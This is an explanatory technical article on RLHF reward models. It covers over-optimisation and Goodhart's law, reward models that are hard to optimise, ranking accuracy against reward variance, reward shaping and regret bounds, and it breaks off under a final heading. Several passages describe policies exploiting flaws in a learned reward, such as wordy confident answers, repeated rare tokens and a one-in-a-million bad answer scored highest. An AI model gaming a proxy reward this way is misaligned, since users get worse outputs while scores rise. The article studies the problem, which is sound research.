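# Over-optimised and hard-to-optimise reward models: why training can fail to maximise a learned reward

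## Training a policy on a learned reward, and two ways it fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Annotators mark the better output in each pair. Engineers fit a model to those choices so that it can score new outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first developed the technique for control problems, such as moving a simulated robot, and language model developers adopted it later.

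The policy is the system being trained. It is a probability distribution over outputs (for a language model with a given prompt) or over actions (for a robot in a given state). The reward model is the learned scorer, and its score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is what people want. Training on a proxy can fail in two ways. The score may rise while the outputs get worse, or it may hardly rise at all. Researchers have had a name for the first failure, over-optimisation, and curves fitted to it since 2022. Most of the systematic work on the second is newer.

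### From comparisons to a score

For a language model, the process normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The result is the starting policy. It generates two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators choose between them. To turn the choices into scores, engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

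$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Adding ten to every score would change nothing. Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$ means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the data set, where $y_w$ is the output the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is large wherever the model scores the rejected output higher. Robots get the same treatment with movements in place of sentences. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit one reward model per user to comparisons between 25-step stretches of simulated running or hopping, and take the average score over the steps.

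The loss covers only the pairs in the data. An output unlike any of them gets whatever score the network happens to generalise to.

### Raising the score

The next stage trains the policy to earn a high proxy reward without straying too far from where it began. In the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give it, up to notation, training maximises

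$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own outputs, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over those same outputs, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, usually the starting policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In code, engineers often subtract the log-ratio directly from each output's reward, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes. The penalty is optional, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many training set-ups for reasoning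 models, where a program can check the answer, now omit it.

Policy-gradient methods do the maximising. They sample outputs from the current policy, score them, compare each score with a baseline, and shift the parameters so that outputs above the baseline become likelier and outputs below it less likely. For $k$ samples $y_1,\dots,y_k$ with rewards $R_i$ and baselines $b_i$, the basic update direction is

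$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,(R_i - b_i)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

The common methods differ mainly in the baseline and in how they restrain each step:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets its baseline from a second trained network, the critic, and clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that one update cannot move the policy far.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, drops the critic and uses the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt.
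- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also drops the critic: as *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) sets it out, it subtracts the mean reward of a group of samples, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping.

Best-of-N samples N outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It is a useful comparison with training because it optimises for the proxy reward without gradient updates, which can go wrong.

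### When the score rises too far

Over-optimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. People had often seen it before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking the true reward through a training run takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for validation, and fitted proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO with no KL penalty, and recorded the gold score along the way.

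Their measure of how far optimisation had gone was $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N the divergence has a formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to $d \approx 2.4$. Two curves fitted the change in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

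Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward climbs with distance and $\beta$ how soon the climb turns into a decline. (The second curve has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right very close to the start, as the paper acknowledges.)

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward under best-of-N is 0.8 at $d=1$ and 1.2 at $d=2$. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, where it is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$, then falls to 0.8 at $d=4$ and zero at $d=5$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the value of $d$ at the maximum.) Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt and reaching $d=4$ would take about 24 million, so with numbers like these nobody would go far past the peak using best-of-N. Reinforcement learning can go far past its peak more easily, because each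 update starts from where the last one ended. That peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d \approx 2.7$ to $d \approx 4.5$.

Gao and colleagues linked the two coefficients to two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If signal and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy is real. This makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it can never make the true reward fall. They suspect that a fall happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy to outputs unlike any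 in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. They attribute most of $\beta$ to this. Larger proxy models had smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ in the reinforcement-learning runs was nearly the same at every size, so a bigger reward model mostly postponed the decline.

One sample prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, best-of-N against a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic, and on this one the score later recovered. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

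The researchers found that the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. The KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also warn against using divergence to compare methods, since PPO diverges much further than best-of-N for the same gain. Their true reward is itself a model fitted to human labels, so the set-up cannot detect any gap between those labels and what people really wanted.

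Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting in *Over Optimization*. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong objective. His examples include wordy, confident answers that are unhelpful, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly.

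### What later work changed

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparison pairs, using $\lambda \log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ as an implicit reward inside the Bradley–Terry loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on a summarisation task, with language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL constraint. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward, which again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Under loose constraints, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, though the largest model trained with one of the methods, IPO, showed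 little or no decline. The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the results are weak evidence for the exact formula.

One explanation is that the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose there are three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts all its probability on the third answer, which no annotator saw.

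The 2022 work left a practical question unanswered: how far it is safe to optimise, given the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the attainable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. While $K$ is the smaller term this is the familiar growth with $d$. Beyond about $\log M$, further divergence brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. The advice that follows is to let the budget grow with the logarithm of the data, so that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The returns are meagre too. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by about 40%.

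The evidence again comes from language models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak true reward. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fit about as well, so the square root is less certain than the broader finding that gains grow far more slowly than the data. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with best-of-N and with a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates ideal KL-penalised training. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

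That last restriction matters for the second failure. In best-of-N, the expected proxy reward of the chosen output never drops as N grows, and it rises whenever the samples differ in score. A law measured this way describes how much true reward a given amount of optimisation produces, but not whether training will achieve that optimisation.

### When the score does not rise

Policy-gradient training may fail to maximise a learned reward. A hard-to-optimise reward model is one whose score a given policy raises very slowly, or not at all, under a given training method and budget. This definition assumes that a higher score is possible. If the score levels off because the policy already produces nearly the best-scoring outputs, training has succeeded, at least as measured by the reward model.

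A run can stall because the update depends on the difference between each reward and its baseline, which is zero if every sample for a prompt earns the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this extreme case for GRPO on problems with right or wrong answers. When all the sampled attempts succeed, or all fail, only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, but near-ties also slow training. Razin and colleagues proved that when a reward model barely separates the outputs a policy is likely to produce (low reward variance), the objective is nearly flat around that policy, and both the proxy and the true reward rise extremely slowly, however accurately the model ranks outputs. Flatness may not be the only obstacle, since earlier work had seen policy gradient drawn towards mediocre outputs at the expense of better ones, according to *When Errors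 Can Be Beneficial* (2026).

| | Over-optimisation | Hard-to-optimise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | keeps rising | rises very slowly or not at all |
| True reward | rises, then falls | usually stays near its starting level |
| Where the fault lies | the proxy has parted from what people want | training has not reached higher-scoring outputs |

Both failures can produce a poor final policy, but the curve of proxy reward over training distinguishes them immediately. Divergence from the starting policy is a weaker guide because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. The distinction matters because stopping training earlier helps with over-optimisation but is the wrong response when the reward is hard to optimise.

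How hard a reward model is to optimise depends on the starting policy, the training method and the budget as well as on the reward itself, and changing any one of these can make the same reward easier or harder to optimise. In experiments with several small language models, Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from one starting policy to the next. Kim and Choi report something similar in simulated robots. One user's reward model can be easy to optimise from the initial policy while another's is not, and training on the same reward can go quite differently from another starting policy.

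The optimisation method matters just as much. For best-of-N, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal, because only the order of the scores affects which output wins. Moving the scores closer together without changing their order therefore makes no difference. Razin and colleagues built a reward model with perfect rankings but tightly clustered scores, and used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with RLOO. The true reward rose much more slowly than with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out.

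In the same experiments, training on some of the imperfect proxies raised the true reward faster over the first couple of passes through the prompts than training on the true reward itself. With long enough training the order can reverse, because the true reward under a proxy levels off sooner and may start to fall. The better reward model after two passes could therefore be the worse one after twenty. The theorem about flat objectives also gives a minimum training time before the reward can rise by a set amount. Within a fixed budget, a very slow run looks the same as one in which the reward will never rise.

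## The case that ranking accuracy decides how good a reward model is

When training produces a poor policy, the reward model is the obvious thing to suspect. A reward model is meant to tell better outputs from worse ones. Ranking accuracy measures how well it does this, as the share of output pairs that it orders the same way as the true reward. Developers can measure accuracy with a set of labelled pairs, without a training run. If accuracy alone determined how good a reward model is, they could choose the one with the highest benchmark score.

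### Why the right order might be enough

If a reward model orders every possible answer to a prompt correctly, the best answer has the highest score. That score stays above the policy's average until the policy gives no other answer, so the policy gradient raises the best answer's probability whenever it is sampled. A policy that has fully maximised the proxy reward has therefore also maximised the true reward. Training can end on a bad answer only if the reward model scored a bad answer above a good one, and optimisation is very good at finding such mistakes. Gao and colleagues suspected that these mistakes caused most of the decline in their own curves.

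For best-of-N, the argument is a proof. If the reward model $r_\phi$ and the true reward $r^*$ rank all outputs in the same order, then among any N samples the one with the highest $r_\phi$ also has the highest $r^*$. No other way of choosing among the same samples can give a higher true reward on any draw, so none can give a higher average, for any policy and any N.

The proof requires perfect accuracy. Below 100%, average accuracy can be a poor guide to which answer a reward model picks. Sixteen samples make 120 pairs. A reward model that ranks the worst sample first and the other fifteen in the right order gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but always picks the worst answer. One that ranks the best sample first and the rest in reverse order gets only 15 pairs right, or 12.5%, yet always picks the best answer. Real errors are less extreme, but some do more harm than others, and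 some newer accuracy measures weight them accordingly.

The accuracy view also explains over-optimisation better than it explains why training sometimes fails to increase the proxy reward. Accuracy measures how well the proxy agrees with the true reward, but training can increase an inaccurate proxy as quickly as an accurate one.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Early benchmarks measured accuracy, with no test of whether it predicted anything about training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, along with sampled answers to test questions that a program can mark right or wrong. They took nine reward models and used each one to train the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model wrote 16 answers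 to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and an answer from a random rank became the rejected one. They then trained the language model on these pairs with DPO. The nine resulting models spent six days on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. Together with three unmodified models included for comparison, they received 12,190 votes.

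Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the policies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when accuracy was measured on each reward model's weakest categories of prompt instead of averaged across all categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated policy of the nine, so size was not a reliable guide. Scores on RewardBench, an older accuracy benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings, so how well accuracy predicts them depends heavily on which pairs it is measured on.

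The correlation of 0.77 rests on only nine points, so a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy was also the best of a dozen measures, and selecting the best tends to overstate its correlation. The design favours accuracy too, because the experiment used the reward model's scores only to rank the 16 answers and did not pass the scores themselves to DPO. If the spacing of scores matters for policy-gradient training, this experiment could not have detected it. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different properties in a reward model.

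Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested both best-of-N and PPO. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For best-of-N, they generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard language-model tests, let each of 113 reward models choose among them, and scored the choices. The reward models' average results correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87. This is about what we would expect from the proof, and the sample is far larger than PPE's. The correlation depends on the generated answers differing in quality, so the researchers deliberately used a fairly weak generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice hardly mattered.

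They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward models | Runs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
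| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

The poor reward models are good evidence for the accuracy view. The researchers deliberately trained three reward models on reversed preferences. The worst scored well below chance, and training on it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But once a reward model is reasonably good, further accuracy has no visible benefit. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 60 to 69 gave PPO results between 59.5 and 60.4, and the one that scored 49.8 gave 60.2. Across the nine runs in the first row, the correlation is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs.

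The last row is stronger evidence against the accuracy view. Its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best three for best-of-16. With PPO, however, the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They also found that reward models tend to score outputs from their own base model's family a little higher than other reward models do, but they did not show that this causes the gap.

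These are final test scores, each from the best checkpoint over a range of settings, so the two reward models in the first row could have differed considerably in how fast they trained the policy without the table showing it. We also can't tell from test scores alone whether the runs in the last row stalled or over-optimised. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF, which seems right, at least if "accuracy" means being clearly better than chance.

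### Correct rewards against noisy ones

Reasoning tasks offer a cleaner comparison because a program can check the final answer and supply a reward with almost no errors. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. They compared correct rewards with random rewards, incorrect rewards, and rewards for format alone, for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers, and for confident output.

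In the main comparison, correct rewards came first on all eleven tests for both models, apart from one tie. On a set of logic puzzles called SynLogic, Qwen rose from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards and to no more than 10.2% with any other kind. On the mathematics test MATH500, though, Qwen reached 71.0% with correct rewards and 70.8% with rewards for confidence. Outside the main comparison, Llama did better on two tests when it trained on the test questions themselves, with its own majority answers as labels, than when it trained on other questions with correct rewards. That comparison changes the training questions as well as the reward, so it is weak evidence about how reward accuracy affects results.

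The result supports preferring an accurate reward to one that carries little or no information about correctness. It does not help a developer choose between reward models with 70% and 75% accuracy, which is the usual decision. The noisy rewards helped mainly where the model was already good at the task, which suggests that the starting policy matters too. Even there they did not always help. On a set of counterfactual puzzles, Llama fell from 86.4% to 83.2% with incorrect rewards.

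### The accuracy paradox

A year earlier, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had claimed in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They worked with T5, a family of older and smaller language models, on a single data set of long answers to factual questions. They fitted separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied their accuracy by training them for between 2 and 5,730 steps. The relevance models ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69%. They then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model, and graded the policies with three further reward models. On all three criteria and at all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

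The design is too weak to show that accuracy does harm. The graders were 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models under test, so any systematic error in the graders directly affects the results. The researchers also searched a grid of reward models for the best policy, and list only one random seed. Even if accuracy made no difference above some modest level, the highest of many noisy results would still usually fall in the middle of the grid, because the middle has more cells than the edge.

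Accuracy is also confounded with the size and spread of a reward model's scores, which change too between 50 and 5,000 training steps. Chen and colleagues noticed that the most successful reward models gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality. They did not test their own explanation, that very accurate reward models cause overfitting. They also stopped runs that moved too far from the reference policy, so policies may have been trained for different amounts of time with different reward models.

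The narrower claim that the most accurate reward model need not produce the best policy still holds. The PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* provide better evidence for it.

### What a ranking leaves undetermined

Two reward functions can agree on every ranking and still differ in how easy they are to learn from. The classic example comes from control problems. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner along the way. They showed that one kind of addition never changes which policy is best. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

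$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the discount applied to each later step. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only the first state's potential remains (terminal states have potential zero), and no action can change it.

Take a corridor with three states. The agent starts in A, can move to B, and from B can move to C, where the run ends. It can also wait in A or go back from B to A. Only reaching C pays, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be zero at A and C, and try two different values at B:

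| Move | Original reward | Shaped, $\Phi(B)=1$ | Shaped, $\Phi(B)=-5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 | −4.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Whole run A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole run A, B, A, B, C | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

For any given complete run, all three reward functions give the same total, so each ranks complete runs with perfect accuracy. The first shaped version rewards the correct first step immediately. The second penalises that step by 4.5 and rewards retreating by 5, so the agent's experience favours staying in A until it has reached C often enough to learn what lies beyond B.

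*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains the converse result that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Suppose an engineer adds a reward of 0.9 for each step from A to B but forgets to add a penalty for the step back. Going straight to C now gives a return of 1.8, while moving back and forth between A and B endlessly gives about 4.7.

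Shaping is like changing a learner's starting point. Wiewiora proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for learners that store an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good the potential is.

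In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of this can be settled with preference data, for finite environments and unlimited data. In their noisy case, annotators choose between two stretches of behaviour with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the total discounted reward of each. In their noiseless case, annotators always choose the stretch with the higher total.

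| Comparisons | What they cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between stretches of any length | Only the reward of moves that are impossible |
| Noisy, between complete runs from a starting state | Shaping by a potential that is equal at all starting states; the reward of moves that no run can reach |
| Noiseless, between stretches of any length | Always the scale of the reward and the reward of impossible moves; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
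| Noiseless, between complete runs from a starting state | At least the scale of the reward, plus everything listed for noisy complete runs; the full extent is an open problem |

The corridor falls under the second and fourth rows. Comparisons between complete runs from A could not distinguish the corridor's three reward functions, however many were collected. Comparisons between shorter stretches could, because B's potential does not cancel in a stretch that ends in B. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when all stretches have the same fixed length, as in Kim and Choi's experiments with simulated robots.

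Noisy comparisons can give more information about rewards than noiseless ones. An annotator preferring one option 73% of the time implies a reward gap of 1, while an annotator preferring it every time shows only that its reward is higher. Inferring the size of the gap requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and each pair to be compared many times, and neither condition holds for real annotators.

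When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. It ranks every pair correctly. An even chance of the worst or best outcome has an expected true reward of 1.5, which is better than a certain reward of 1 from the middle outcome. But the reward model gives the gamble an expected score of 1.5 and the middle outcome a score of 2, so maximising the learned reward leads to the worse choice. Consistent with this, Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons may not be enough to identify the best policy in an environment with random transitions, although most other kinds of data they studied are enough when the environment stays the same.

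A language model's policy is a kind of gamble, so the same numbers apply to it. Suppose a policy starts by giving the worst and best answers equally often, then moves to always giving the middle one. Its average proxy reward rises from 1.5 to 2 while its average true reward falls from 1.5 to 1, so it is over-optimised even though the proxy has perfect ranking accuracy. Further training may correct this, because the proxy reward is highest for the best answer, but a limited budget or a KL penalty can stop the policy before it gets there.

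Shaping matters less for language models in the usual set-up, where a whole answer counts as one step and earns one score. A potential then adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt, and the baseline removes it. But a ranking doesn't determine the gaps between scores, and those gaps affect even the ideal result of training. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and two answers that start out equally likely, a score gap of 1 raises the better answer's probability to 88%, while a gap of 0.1 raises it only to 55%. Lowering $\lambda$ tenfold would make up for the smaller gap, but the same $\lambda$ applies to every other prompt. Speed is a separate problem, since Razin and colleagues proved that an accurate reward model can train a policy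 very slowly.

### Low error, high regret

Even an almost perfect accuracy figure applies only to the outputs it was measured on. Lukas (2025), summarising a paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, considers how much regret a policy can have if it is optimal for a reward model with low average error on its training distribution. Regret is the policy's shortfall in true reward from the best possible policy, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the training data give every state and action some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest case, and for anything like a language model that probability is too small for this guarantee to be practical.

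Suppose one terrible answer makes up a millionth of the data, and the reward model wrongly scores it above all others but makes no other mistake. At most two random pairs in a million include that answer, so ranking accuracy is at least 99.9998%. The policy that maximises this reward model gives the terrible answer every time, so its regret is the maximum possible.

A KL penalty makes the mistake harder to exploit but doesn't rule it out. The formula for the ideal policy implies that a score advantage of about $14\lambda$ is enough to bring a one-in-a-million answer to even odds, and each further $2.3\lambda$ multiplies the odds by ten. Lukas reports a general theorem of this kind for RLHF. If every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, then preference data sampled from that policy cannot guarantee low regret. His example is a chatbot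 whose reward model was trained on many harmful answers, but hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space.

More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Suppose there are 100 bad policies, no two of which ever produce the same output. Whatever the training distribution, the outputs of at least one policy make up at most 1% of it. A reward model can then favour that policy and still have an average error of only 1%.

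All of this is worst-case reasoning. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, however unlikely real training is to produce it, and Lukas says that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A defender of accuracy can also reply that the test pairs were the wrong ones, and that accuracy should be measured on the outputs the policy will produce during training. That is reasonable, but it makes accuracy much less attractive as a measure, because those outputs aren't available before training starts.

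The theorems also concern the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, which training may never find. Policy gradient can directly reinforce only the answers it samples. A run that samples a few hundred thousand answers could easily miss a reward model error that affects one answer in a million, unless high scores for similar answers lead the policy towards it.

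## The case that low reward variance is what makes a reward hard to maximise

Policy gradient works with the gaps between scores, which a ranking leaves open. Reward variance measures how wide those gaps are among a policy's own outputs. For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y)-V)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

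where $V$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt and $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples. The right-hand form is half the average squared gap between two samples. Outputs that the policy hardly ever produces hardly count, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparisons between reward models only make sense on a common scale.

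### Why a narrow spread means a small gradient

Take one prompt and a policy with a separate parameter $\theta_y$ for each possible output, which a softmax turns into probabilities: $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{z} e^{\theta_{z}}$. Researchers call this a tabular policy. Raising $\theta_y$ raises the probability of $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers that of every other output $z$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(z)$. The effect on the average reward $V = \sum_z \pi(z) r(z)$ is therefore

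$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

An output contributes to the gradient only if the policy is reasonably likely to produce it and its score differs from the average. Adding up the absolute values of all the entries gives the average distance of a score from the mean, which can never exceed the standard deviation:

$$\sum_y \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|r(y)-V| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]}$$

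Low reward variance makes the gradient small whether or not $V$ is close to the highest possible reward. A policy that produces only bad outputs with nearly equal scores has as small a gradient as one that produces only excellent ones. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference policy.

The inequality is only an upper limit, so a high variance does not guarantee a large gradient. If one output in a thousand scores 1 and all the others score 0, the standard deviation is 0.032, but the absolute values of the gradient entries add up to only 0.002.

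### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | Poor answer | Decent answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score from model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Gradient entry under A | −0.0024 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |
| Score from model B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
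| Gradient entry under B | −0.2097 | 0.2094 | 0.0002 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, because it scores the decent answer above the best one. But the policy almost always gives the poor or the decent answer, and A's scores for these two differ by only 0.01. The length of the gradient is about 0.003 under A and 0.30 under B. The true reward starts at 0.15 and initially rises about 95 times faster under B.

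With exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no KL penalty, raising the true reward to 0.35 takes 3.6 units of training time under B and about 360 under A. Training under B always ends with the decent answer, for a true reward of 0.5. Training under A also moves to the decent answer first, but eventually reaches the best answer and a true reward of 1. The best answer replaces the decent one only after about 1,700 units. If training stops before then, B gives at least as high a true reward as A in this example.

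A KL penalty can make B better than A even with unlimited training time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective under A gives the best answer only 13% of the time and has a true reward of 0.27, compared with 0.50 for the corresponding policy under B. With $\lambda = 0.05$, A is better, and the policy that maximises its penalised objective has a true reward of 0.96.

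### The same bound for language models

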